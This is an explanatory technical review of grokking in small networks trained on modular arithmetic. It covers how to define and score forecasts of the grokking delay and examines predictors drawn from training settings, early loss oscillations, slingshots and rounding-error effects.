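# Forecasting the Delay Before Grokking from Early Training Signals

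## What grokking is and what a forecast of it must state

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. The network soon answers nearly all of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on other examples of the same task stays low for thousands of steps. Then that accuracy climbs, often abruptly, to near 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI described and named the pattern in *Grokking* (2022), having first presented the work at a workshop in 2021.

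During the delay before grokking, training accuracy is already at its ceiling and test accuracy barely moves. Those two curves alone are not enough to tell whether the delay will last another thousand steps or another hundred thousand, or whether it will end at all. Attempts to forecast grokking therefore use the settings of the run, its behavior over the first few hundred steps, or some quantity inside the network.

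### The modular addition task

Researchers usually study grokking on small arithmetic tables, most commonly addition modulo 97. Each cell holds the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Both numbers run from 0 to 96, so the table has 97² = 9,409 cells. The experimenter randomly selects a fraction r of the cells, called the training fraction, as training data and holds back the rest as test data (many papers call it validation data). The network has to fill in the held-out cells, a task that Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku. Random guessing gets about 1% of them right. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

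The training fraction varies between studies. Manir and Rupa (2026), in the preprint *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, train on 20% of the table, or 1,882 pairs. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, train on 40%, or about 3,764. Some authors also treat a + b and b + a as the same example, which reduces the table from 9,409 cells to 4,753, so equal fractions in two papers can mean different amounts of data.

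A run from Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, serves well as an example. The network is a small transformer, the design that also underlies language models, with two layers and roughly 400,000 weights besides those that encode the symbols. It reads the symbols a, +, b and = and gives a probability to each possible answer. The optimizer, AdamW, changes the weights W at each step t by the rule

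W_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ) W_t − η u_t

u_t is the gradient of the training loss after AdamW has averaged it over recent steps and rescaled it for each weight. The learning rate η sets the step size, and the weight decay λ sets how strongly the factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks every weight towards zero. Notsawo and colleagues use η = 0.0001 and λ = 1 by default, which shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step. Without gradient updates, this would halve the weights over 7,000 steps. The weight norm ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures their overall size, and V is its square. One family of theories links the end of the delay to the decline of this norm.

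The example run trains on half of the data and fits its training set before step 300, but its test accuracy does not reach the same level until near step 7,000. Another run on the same task with the same training fraction had still not generalized after 10,000 steps.

### Memorization time, grokking time and the delay

The memorization time T_mem is the first step at which training accuracy reaches a set threshold, usually 99%. The grokking time T_grok is the first step at which test accuracy reaches a set threshold. The grokking delay is T_grok − T_mem. In the example run, the delay is about 6,700 steps, more than twenty times T_mem.

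These definitions leave the thresholds open, and researchers set them differently. Notsawo and colleagues require 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses 99% for both, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 99% on the training data and 98% on the test data. A gap of a point or two makes little difference when test accuracy rises steeply, but in some runs it rises more gradually.

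In the best-known grokking run, Power and colleagues trained on division modulo 97 without weight decay. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but test accuracy hardly improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The delay measured to the first visible rise is therefore about a tenth as long as the delay measured to 99%. A 100% threshold would exclude the baseline run of Manir and Rupa altogether, although it is a textbook example of grokking. Its test accuracy crosses 99% at step 33,000, for a delay of 32,000 steps, and then settles at about 99.35% until training stops at step 400,000.

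*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves a theorem in which the delay depends on the target test accuracy p. The network reaches accuracies up to some value p_fast in a time that does not grow with the size of the problem. Delay is possible only for targets above p_fast, and under strong regularization some targets are never reached.

A study must also decide how long a delay must be to count as grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* counts any delay above zero, provided that all ten random seeds show one (a seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights). Wang and colleagues keep their runs with weight decay 1, which take about 3,400 steps to reach 99% test accuracy. They exclude their runs with weight decay 2 as early generalization, because these reach that accuracy by step 1,528 on average. Notsawo and colleagues, for simplicity, call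 every run that generalizes a grokking run. Their method therefore predicts whether a network will generalize within the steps allowed, whatever the delay.

### What to forecast, and when

"Predicting grokking" can mean predicting whether a run will grok, when it will grok, or whether the transition is near. Notsawo and colleagues try to predict whether a run will grok from oscillations in the early training loss. Truong and colleagues use the decay of the weight norm to compute the number of steps before it groks. Wang and colleagues build an alarm for when the transition is near, though they say it is not a universal early-warning predictor. A good answer to one question may not help with the others, since a correct "yes" at step 400 is compatible with a delay of 3,000 steps or of 300,000.

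When in the run the forecast is made matters just as much. A forecast made before training starts can use only the settings: the task, the training fraction, the architecture, the learning rate and the weight decay. It needs no training compute, but it gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, and those runs can differ enormously. Manir and Rupa trained one two-layer network five times, changing only the random seed. Four runs grokked, at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000, and the fifth had not grokked when training stopped at step 400,000.

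A few hundred steps into training, the forecaster can also use the early loss curve, as Notsawo and colleagues do with the first 400 steps. At memorization, when the network has just fitted its training data, the forecaster can add the network's state, including its weight norm, and the whole delay still lies ahead. During the delay, the forecaster can keep measuring and update the forecast. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by the same small Hanoi team, tracks how evenly the network's internal activity spreads over its available dimensions. In the paper's ten runs, this quantity fell below a threshold on average 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99%.

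Grokking is easier to forecast shortly before it happens, and percentage errors can hide this. Suppose a run groks at step 20,000, and at step 19,000 someone forecasts that it will grok immediately. The forecast is off by 1,000 steps, which is 5% of the grokking time but 100% of the time that remained. The spectral-entropy preprint reports an average error of 4.1% for its forecasts of the remaining time, along with a 95% interval of ±6,000 steps, about half of the mean lead time of 12,370 steps. The 4.1% is hard to interpret without knowing the step at which each forecast was made and what the error was divided by.

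### How to score a forecast

The table below lists six invented runs. In each, a forecaster predicts the delay when the model memorizes the training data, and a separate alarm monitors the run from then on. The experimenter stops every run at step 25,000.

| Run | T_mem | T_grok | True delay | Forecast delay | Error | Alarm at step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 4,300 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 3,500 | 800 |
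| B | 300 | 8,300 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 25% | 7,100 | 1,200 |
| C | 400 | 10,400 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 10,900 | none (late) |
| D | 400 | 20,400 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 40% | 18,400 | 2,000 |
| E | 300 | not by 25,000 | over 24,700 | 15,000 | at least 39% | 6,000 | false alarm |
| F | 500 | not by 25,000 | over 24,500 | 40,000 | unknown | no alarm | – |

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the forecast error as a percentage of the true value. It is 25% over runs A to D. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order of the runs and ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. The forecasts for A to D rise in the same order as the true delays, so the rank correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if every forecast were ten times too large. A high rank correlation therefore shows that a signal sorts fast runs from slow ones, but not that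 it can predict how many steps to wait. Wang and colleagues also compute a rank correlation within single runs, between their signal and the later change in test accuracy, but this is weak evidence of whether the signal can sort different runs by delay.

For alarms, lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the grokking time. The alarm came early enough in A, B and D, with a median lead of 1,200 steps, and too late in C. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-grokking runs on which an alarm fires, here one of two, or 50%. Lead time and false-alarm rate should be reported together, because an alarm that fires at step 1 of every run has a long lead time but a false-alarm rate of 100%. The number of runs used to calculate a rate also matters. Wang and colleagues test on 5 grokking and 12 non-grokking runs, so each additional false alarm raises their false-alarm rate by about 8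 percentage points.

Runs E and F are censored, meaning the experimenter stopped them before they grokked, though they might have grokked with more steps. *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (2025) gives the example of a clinical trial with a fixed end date, where a patient still alive at the end has a survival time longer than the follow-up by an unknown amount. Censored runs still carry some information. The forecast for E has already failed, because the run passed the predicted step without generalizing, while F stopped too early to prove its forecast wrong. A MAPE over A to D leaves out both runs. The alarm on E counts as false because E had not grokked by step 25,000, but the run might have grokked later.

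The step at which training stops can change the measured delay. Manir and Rupa report a mean delay of 72,000 steps for their two-layer network, averaged over the four seeds that grokked. Had they stopped at step 100,000, they would have missed the slowest of the four and reported a mean of 26,000. Wang and colleagues judge their runs at step 6,000, although they note that some of their seeds without weight decay generalize only after 500,000 steps. Notsawo and colleagues fit a curve for the usual grokking time at each training fraction and stop other runs 1,000 steps after that time. They acknowledge that a run stopped this way might still have grokked later.

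Finally, a forecaster should score the rule on held-out runs, meaning runs that played no part in choosing or fitting it. With a dozen candidate signals and an adjustable threshold for each, some rule will match ten runs by luck. Truong and colleagues fit the constants of their weight-norm formula on one combination of settings and report a mean absolute percentage error of 17.7% on 26 held-out runs with other settings. They estimate that runs with identical settings vary by about 20%, which suggests that a better formula could improve little on those tasks. That 20% may not apply to other setups, since grokking times differ almost tenfold across Manir and Rupa's five seeds.

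### Signals that arrive too late or need the answers

Some quantities track grokking closely but are of little use for forecasting it, most clearly those that can be measured only afterwards. The theory of Truong and colleagues, for example, uses the squared weight norm on the plateau that follows grokking, which an experimenter can measure only in a run that has already grokked. A formula containing this value may explain a delay, but to forecast one, the experimenter has to replace the value with a threshold calibrated on earlier runs. The same caution applies to any signal whose peak or turning point can be recognized only after the curve has come down.

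A signal computed from test labels has to forecast grokking better than test accuracy does, since anyone with those labels can plot test accuracy. This is hard when the threshold is 99%, because test accuracy starts rising before it gets there. In the division run of Power and colleagues, an alarm triggered when test accuracy first left chance level would have given roughly 900,000 steps of warning. A signal that needs no test labels avoids this objection and would also work where labeled test data are scarce. Wang and colleagues compute their signal from 100 training examples and use test accuracy only to mark when grokking happened so they can score the forecasts.

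### What a good forecast would save

Notsawo and colleagues give a practical reason for forecasting grokking: it appears only for some settings, and finding them takes many long runs. Suppose a sweep covers 100 settings at 10,000 steps each, a million steps in all. If the first 400 steps of each run were enough to pick out the 20 promising settings, the experimenter would need 40,000 steps for the early readings and 192,000 to finish those 20 runs, a saving of 77%. Nearly all of the saving comes from correctly predicting that a run will not grok. Correctly predicting that a run will grok saves no steps on that run, though the experimenter could use a forecast of when it will grok to decide how many steps to allow. Wrongly predicting that a run will not grok also saves steps, but a setting that is merely slow is then recorded as one that never groks.

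An alarm during the delay saves much less computation. If it comes 1,020 steps before a run groks at step 20,000, about 95% of the computation is already done. The alarm is then mainly useful for deciding whether to extend a run that is about to hit its limit, or when to start saving copies of the network more often. The possible savings per run are also small so far. Manir and Rupa's 400,000-step baseline run took 611 seconds on a laptop graphics card. Forecasts are worthwhile in large sweeps of such runs, and would save far more if networks that take much more computation to train showed the same kind of delay.

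## What the training settings predict before training starts

After finishing a sweep, an experimenter can forecast the grokking delay of a new run before training it, using the delays of earlier runs with similar settings. An early training signal is therefore worth computing only if it predicts the delay more accurately.

### The amount of training data

Networks grok sooner when they train on a larger share of the table. Notsawo and colleagues trained their transformer at a range of training fractions and fitted a power law to the grokking time:

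T_grok = a·r^(−γ) + b

The exponent γ sets how steeply the time falls as the training fraction r grows, and b is a floor that more data can't lower. For addition modulo 97, the reported fit has γ = 7.73, a = 1.09 × 10^15 and b = 1,443. The law was also fitted to multiplication in the permutation group S5, where the network sees two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and has to name the reordering they combine to make. That fit has γ = 1.18, a = 1.85 × 10^6 and b = 0.

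These constants give plausible step counts only if r is a percentage, which the paper does not specify. The addition formula gives about 2 × 10^17 steps with r = 0.5 and about 1,500 with r = 50. With r as a percentage, the two fits give the following results.

| Training fraction | T_grok, addition modulo 97 | T_grok, multiplication in S5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97,000 | 53,900 |
| 30% | 5,600 | 33,400 |
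| 50% | 1,520 | 18,300 |

Training on 30% of the data instead of 20% cuts the time by a factor of 17 on addition but only 1.6 on S5. A forecaster therefore cannot reuse the exponent from an old task, and has to let several runs grok on the new one first. Even on the same task, the law can be far off. The example run of Notsawo and colleagues, at 50% of the data, took about 7,000 steps, more than four times what the law predicts. A different learning rate or weight decay may explain the gap, since the paper says only that the fitted runs used settings known to produce grokking.

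### A formula for four settings

The most direct baseline comes from a single-author study, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. It covers 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, with one seed each and a limit of 150,000 steps. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of layers without the attention mechanism of a transformer, and they learn addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 384 runs, 28 diverged, 297 reached 95% test accuracy and 59 did not reach it in time. Over the 297 runs that grokked, the fitted formula is

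T_grok ∝ H^(−0.27) · r^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width of the network. Both exponents for the optimizer are shallower than the 1/(ηλ) scaling that weight-norm theories predict and that *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports across 293 runs.

Over the ranges in the sweep, the formula implies that the amount of training data changes the grokking time by a factor of about 11, weight decay by 9, learning rate by 5.5 and width by 1.5. Weight decay has the strongest rank correlation with the grokking time, at −0.52, compared with −0.41 for data. Kataria concludes from the exponents that data matters far more than anything else, but exponents can mislead here because the sweep varies weight decay and learning rate thirtyfold and the training fraction only about threefold, from 0.3 to 0.97.

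Kataria tested an extended formula, with terms for pairs of settings, by predicting runs left out of the fit. Each test left out all runs that shared one value of a setting, such as every run of a given width. Depending on the setting, the median forecast missed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth missed by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. Half of the forecasts for runs that grok at step 10,000 would therefore fall between roughly 6,700 and 15,000.

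That is a respectable result for a forecast that needs no training, but it slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the test covers only runs that grokked and a forecaster does not know in advance which ones will. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which includes the 59 unfinished runs as censored. Given two runs, this model correctly predicts which will grok first about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

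### Which settings grok at all

In Kataria's sweep, 83% of the completed runs grokked. A signal used to predict whether a run will grok has to be more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, and more accurate than a prediction based on the training settings alone.

Such a map, called a phase diagram, shows the outcomes of many runs across two or more settings. Liu and colleagues drew phase diagrams for grokking in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), and Notsawo and colleagues adopt that paper's four categories of outcome. In "confusion", the network does poorly on both training and test data. In "memorization", it fits only the training data. In "comprehension", it does well on both without a long delay, and in "grokking", it does so only after a long delay.

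Studies that map outcomes across training settings disagree about weight decay (λ). In Kataria's study, nearly every run with λ of at least 1 groks, compared with fewer than 60% at λ = 0.1. Notsawo and colleagues, who trained a transformer on half of the addition table, found the most generalization at small learning rates and small weight decay. Both studies used AdamW, so the optimizer does not explain the disagreement, but their networks and the grids of settings they tested differed.

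In a preprint, Manir and Rupa ran a more controlled sweep on addition modulo 97, varying depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay. They trained on the same 20% of the table, mostly with three to five seeds per setting. They trained MLPs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale the gradient for each weight as AdamW does, and transformers with AdamW. Their weight-decay runs, which had a limit of 400,000 steps, gave these results.

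| Network | Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, SGD | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,300 |
| | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,300 |
| | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 6 | did not memorize |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,700 |
| | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,300 |
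| | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,300 |
| | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

Manir and Rupa describe a narrow "Goldilocks" range of weight decay, which is much more accurate for the MLP than for the transformer. The MLP grokked reliably only over a tenfold range, and at twice the weight decay that made it grok fastest, it could not even fit the training data within 60,000 steps. The transformer grokked at every value they tried from 0.1 to 5, the largest they tested.

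The lower edge of the range may partly reflect how long the runs lasted. For the MLP, ten times more weight decay shortened the delay almost ninefold. If that trend held at lower weight decay, λ = 0.00005 would need about 440,000 steps, which is close to what the one successful run took. λ = 0.00001 would need over two million, so those runs may have been five times too short.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, describe making this mistake. They had held the weight norm of some networks 30% above its usual value at grokking. None of these networks grokked within 20,000 steps, so they reported that a high norm prevents grokking. When they extended the limit to 30,000 steps, at least 12 of 16 seeds grokked at each learning rate. The same doubt applies to Kataria's conjecture that weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalization however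 long training lasts. In one of Kataria's own settings with a weight decay of 0.3, all five seeds grokked, after about 1,360 steps on average.

### A minimum amount of data

Too little data may be a more permanent obstacle to grokking than too little weight decay. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network trained on a dataset below a critical size will not grok however long it trains. A network can fit its training data with a memorizing circuit, an internal mechanism that stores individual answers, or with a generalizing circuit, which works for any input. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits (the raw scores for each possible answer) from a small weight norm. Larger logits on correct answers lower the training loss, while weight decay penalizes the norm, so training eventually strengthens the more efficient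 circuit.

The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient with each extra training example because it has another answer to store. The generalizing circuit doesn't, because it already gets the new example right. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient on a tiny dataset, but as the dataset grows, it should reach a critical size, D_crit, where the two circuits are equally efficient. When the dataset is well above D_crit, the network memorizes first, because the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, and groks later. When it is well below D_crit, the network keeps relying on the memorizing circuit.

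Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this account and report confirming both. In "ungrokking", a network that has already grokked loses its test accuracy when trained further on a dataset smaller than D_crit. This is good evidence for the theory because the network had already found the generalizing circuit, so difficulty finding it can't explain the failure. In "semi-grokking", a network trained near D_crit improves late but only partly, to 83% test accuracy in their example. A study with a 95% threshold would record that run as never grokking.

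The theory also implies that D_crit does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some, although the delay may depend on it. If so, a run with enough data will eventually grok even if weak weight decay makes it slow, but a run with too little data never will. A power law in r cannot represent this difference because it gives a finite grokking time for every fraction above zero. Notsawo and colleagues fitted their power law only to fractions of 20% and above, and they warn that it breaks down as r approaches zero. The very steep exponent for addition might mean that 20% is close to the threshold, though they did not test this. The main limitation for forecasters is that the theory does not give the threshold's value, so they still have to find it by training networks on each task.

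### When rounding error stops learning

Without weight decay, a run can also fail for a reason that has little to do with the task. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace many such failures to what they call softmax collapse. The softmax function turns the logits z_k into probabilities, and the loss on an example with correct answer y is

−log( e^(z_y) / Σ_k e^(z_k) )

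Once the network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering this loss by scaling up all its logits, which leaves its answers unchanged. Eventually the correct logit is so much larger than the others that their terms in the softmax sum are lost to rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below 2^(−23), about one ten-millionth, to 1 gives exactly 1. The other terms are that small once the correct logit leads each of the others by about 16. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that comes from the correct answer.

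Prieto and colleagues trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted the examples affected by softmax collapse. With larger training sets, test accuracy started to rise but stopped when the collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With 40% of the data, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. When they replaced the softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially for positive logits, the network grokked on the same 40% without weight decay.

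More training steps would probably not have helped the collapsed runs, unlike the runs that Manir and Rupa may have stopped too early. The experiment also shows that a forecast must account for numerical precision and the form of the loss, which researchers seldom vary in sweeps. Input encoding also matters. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate input, training and test accuracy rose together, so there was no delay to forecast.

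### Architecture and random seeds

Knowing the architecture gives limited help in predicting the delay. With each network at its best weight decay, Manir and Rupa found a mean delay over five seeds of 26,800 steps for the MLP and 50,800 for the transformer. This ratio of 1.90 replaces the 1.11 reported in their abstract, but it is also uncertain, because the transformer's standard deviation was 38,700 steps and an earlier set of three seeds at the same settings averaged only 24,000. The two networks also used different optimizers. The activation function had a clearer effect in one MLP, which took 4.3 times as long to grok with ReLU as with the smoother GELU. But at another width, learning rate and weight decay, GELU never grokked and ReLU did in two of five runs, so a forecaster cannot treat the choice of activation function as multiplying the delay by a fixed factor.

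The delay varies between seeds even when the settings are the same, which limits how accurate any forecast from settings can be. Truong and colleagues put this variation at about 20%, but Kataria reran ten settings with five seeds each and found a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8%. Kataria reports a maximum of 18% in the text, but the table includes a setting at 68%, where the runs averaged only 350 steps and one of the five failed to grok.

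In Manir and Rupa's first comparison of architectures, the delays in the five MLP runs ranged from 40,000 to 54,000 steps. The best single forecast for all five, chosen with hindsight, is 44,000 steps, with a mean absolute percentage error of 8%. The five transformer delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps, and the best single forecast for them, also chosen with hindsight, has an error of 29%.

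Only information from the run itself can bring the error below this floor. Kataria's formula is far above it on most settings. Its typical error is about 50% where seeds differ by 8%, so most of the error comes from the formula and not from chance. An early signal could beat such a formula just by making up for its poor fit. Comparing the signal with the average delay of earlier runs at exactly the same settings would be a harder test.

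## Oscillations in the early training loss

Notsawo and colleagues were the first to propose forecasting grokking from the training run and not only from its settings. They noticed that the training curves of networks that grok tend to oscillate, and conjectured that oscillations in the first few hundred steps indicate whether a network will generalize thousands of steps later. The forecast uses only the training loss, which training scripts already record, so it takes very little extra compute and no test data.

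### From a loss curve to one number

The method treats the training loss L(t) over the first 400 steps as a signal, much as an engineer would treat a sound recording. The networks train on the full training set at every step, so the random choice of examples adds no noise to the curve. A filter first removes the slow fall of the loss and leaves the oscillations around it. A Fourier transform then splits what remains into sine waves of different frequencies ω, with |F(ω)|² as the power at each frequency. Three numbers that Hjorth introduced in 1970 to describe brain recordings summarize these powers. With

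m_n = ∫ ω^n |F(ω)|² dω

the three Hjorth parameters, as Notsawo and colleagues write them, are

activity = m_0, mobility = √(m_2 / m_0), complexity = √(m_4 / m_2)

Activity (also called spectral energy in the paper) is the total power of the oscillations and equals the variance of the filtered loss, up to a constant factor. Mobility is an average frequency. Hjorth's original complexity shows how closely a signal resembles a pure sine wave, because it divides the expression above by the mobility so that a pure sine scores exactly 1. The paper omits this division, so its version of complexity does not show the intended resemblance.

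Suppose the filtered loss is a pure sine wave, L(t) = A sin(ωt), and the window covers a whole number of cycles. The activity is the variance of the loss, which is A²/2 because the square of a sine averages ½. The slope of the wave is Aω cos(ωt), which has a variance of A²ω²/2. Mobility is the square root of the ratio of the slope's variance to the activity, which is ω. The table gives three examples.

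| Size of oscillation, A | Period | Activity | Mobility (per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 steps | 0.005 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 20 steps | 0.020 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.63 |

Activity quadruples when an oscillation doubles in size but doesn't change when its frequency doubles. Notsawo and colleagues say in a blog post on the paper that they used activity, so their forecast depends on the size of the early oscillations, not their frequency. They also claim in the post that generalization correlates strongly with the frequency of the oscillations, which activity cannot measure.

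The descriptions of the filter contradict each other. According to the abstract and the blog post, the method quantifies the low-frequency components of the loss, but according to the main text it removes them, because a steady downward trend is not an oscillation. The main text also calls the filter "low-pass", which usually means that it keeps low frequencies and removes high ones. Removing the trend makes more sense, but the paper gives no cut-off frequency, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess one.

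That guess matters because the trend is probably much larger than the oscillations. An untrained network that gives all 97 answers equal probability has a loss of ln 97, or about 4.6. If the loss falls in a straight line to zero over 300 steps and stays there, its variance over 400 steps is about 2.3, more than 400 times the activity in the first row of the table. Even a small remainder of the trend could therefore outweigh the oscillations, and the activity would mostly measure how fast the network memorizes. Memorization speed might also help predict generalization, but that would be a different finding from the one the paper reports.

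Notsawo and colleagues connect the Hjorth parameters to the shape of the loss surface through gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. If G is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, then

dL/dt = −‖G‖²

d²L/dt² = 2 GᵀHG

Mobility involves the first of these expressions and complexity involves both, so the information about curvature is in the complexity. Notsawo and colleagues used activity, which involves neither. A more basic problem with the derivation is that the loss can't oscillate under gradient flow. It can only fall, since −‖G‖² is never positive. They acknowledge in an appendix that optimizers such as Adam, on which AdamW is based, don't have this property, but they don't revise the derivation.

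### Two maps that look alike

In the main experiment, Notsawo and colleagues trained their two-layer transformer with AdamW on half the data, over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. They then mapped the activity over the first 400 steps and the test accuracy at step 10,000 across this grid. The two maps looked similar, both here and at several other training fractions. They also plotted activity directly against final accuracy.

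The paper gives no correlation coefficient, hit rate or false-alarm rate, so readers have to judge the match by eye. It also does not test the method on held-out runs. It sets no threshold, so an experimenter who measures an activity of 0.005 in a new run has no rule for deciding whether to continue it.

Even the direction of the forecast is uncertain. Notsawo and colleagues say in their abstract that certain early oscillations mean grokking will follow. To support the idea of an early signal, they cite Jiang and colleagues (2019), who compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalization and whose results suggest that networks that are harder to optimize at first generalize better in the end. But Notsawo and colleagues found the most generalization at small learning rates, and they say that large learning rates increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. They attribute this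 to the extra oscillations appearing mainly later in training, near a minimum of the loss. As they point out, a negative correlation could be informative too, but a forecaster who chooses the direction after seeing the results needs new runs to test the choice.

### The slingshot mechanism

The conjecture came from a related finding at Apple. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle that begins after a network has fitted its training data. The weight norm of the last layer grows rapidly while the training loss stays close to zero. Then the loss spikes, the network gets some training examples wrong again, and its internal features change quickly. The norm levels off, the loss falls, and the cycle can start again.

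The main example is a transformer with about 450,000 weights, trained on division modulo 97 using Adam and no weight decay. It fits the training data around step 300, but its test accuracy starts to improve only after step 100,000. The jumps in test accuracy usually coincided with slingshots. The same transformer trained with SGD showed neither slingshots nor generalization in 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

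Thilak and colleagues also varied ε, a small constant in Adam's update rule. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients plus ε, so ε limits the step when gradients are tiny. Smaller values of ε produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. At the largest value, 10^(−5), there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps. This doesn't establish that slingshots cause grokking, because a large ε also shrinks all of Adam's other steps once the loss is close to zero. The network may have failed to generalize because its weights had almost stopped changing.

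The link is also limited to training without weight decay or similar regularization. When Thilak and colleagues added weight decay, the slingshots disappeared and the network reached high test accuracy much sooner. Notsawo and colleagues omit this condition when they write that grokking does not occur without slingshots, even though their own default weight decay is 1. Slingshots are not necessary for grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, report that many of their one-layer transformers grokked without slingshots under weight decay. Manir and Rupa's MLPs also grokked with SGD, an optimizer with which Thilak and colleagues never observed a slingshot.

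Slingshots also typically appear long after memorization, which is another problem for the forecast because the 400-step window ends only about 100 steps after the example run of Notsawo and colleagues has memorized its data. The early oscillations may be closer to the catapult mechanism, in which a large learning rate makes the loss rise early in training before the model settles in a flatter region. Thilak and colleagues distinguish catapults from slingshots because catapults occur early, do not repeat and do not require an adaptive optimizer.

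Notsawo and colleagues suggest sharp curvature as the source of the oscillations. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a step along a direction with gradient g and curvature h changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ −ηg² + ½η²hg²

The change is positive when h is greater than 2/η, which is 20,000 at their default learning rate. The step then overshoots the bottom of a valley in the loss surface and lands higher up on the other side. Their runs use AdamW, which rescales each gradient, so this exact limit does not apply to them, though AdamW can overshoot too. In their account, a network that has memorized its data moves slowly along a narrow valley of solutions that don't generalize, and it groks when it escapes. The oscillations would come from the valley's steep walls. But a network that never escapes is in a valley with the same walls, so this account does not explain why oscillations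 should distinguish the networks that escape from those that don't.

They also tested the effect of smaller spikes by clipping the gradient, which means scaling it down whenever its norm exceeds a set limit. Clipping reduced the spikes and slowed generalization but did not prevent it, and a very low learning rate had much the same effect. Large spikes are therefore unnecessary for generalization in these runs. It is harder to tell whether they help, because clipping also limits the large gradients of early training, and a lower learning rate slows all of training. The paper does not report the early activity of the clipped runs. If clipping reduced that too, a rule that uses oscillations to predict grokking could have rejected runs that later generalized.

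### Slingshots as a rounding error

Nanda and colleagues found an early clue to the cause of slingshots when they produced them in a one-layer transformer by computing the loss less precisely. Prieto and colleagues suspected that slingshots were connected to softmax collapse, the rounding problem that stops learning in some runs without weight decay, but they left the question open. They thought slingshots might help networks generalize by moving them away from a complete collapse. Two preprints from 2026 give strong evidence that rounding causes slingshots.

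Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, removed the spikes by computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and keeping the network's weights in 32-bit. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits of an example sum to zero. Softmax collapse sets the gradient for the correct logit to exactly zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers stay slightly positive. This imbalance makes the last layer's weights and its input features drift in opposite directions, and both drifts grow exponentially. Eventually the correct logit's lead shrinks on some examples, and its gradient suddenly returns.

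By the time the gradient returns, Adam has adjusted to many steps of tiny gradients, so it divides the new gradient by a very small number and takes a very large step. Liu and colleagues estimate that the gradient signal rises from about 3 × 10^(−9) to 1.2 × 10^(−7), which would change each weight by about 4 × 10^(−4) in one step. They observed changes of this size at the spike, compared with about 10^(−5) before it. Forcing the gradients to add up to zero also eliminated the spikes, which is good evidence for their explanation.

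*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) corrected the rounding error in the loss itself. In a transformer learning addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, the corrected loss removed the slingshots, made grokking faster on all five seeds and raised the average final test accuracy from 94% to 100%. In a network that learned a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a single spike near step 1,250 cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% under the standard loss. With the corrected loss, test accuracy kept rising to 85%.

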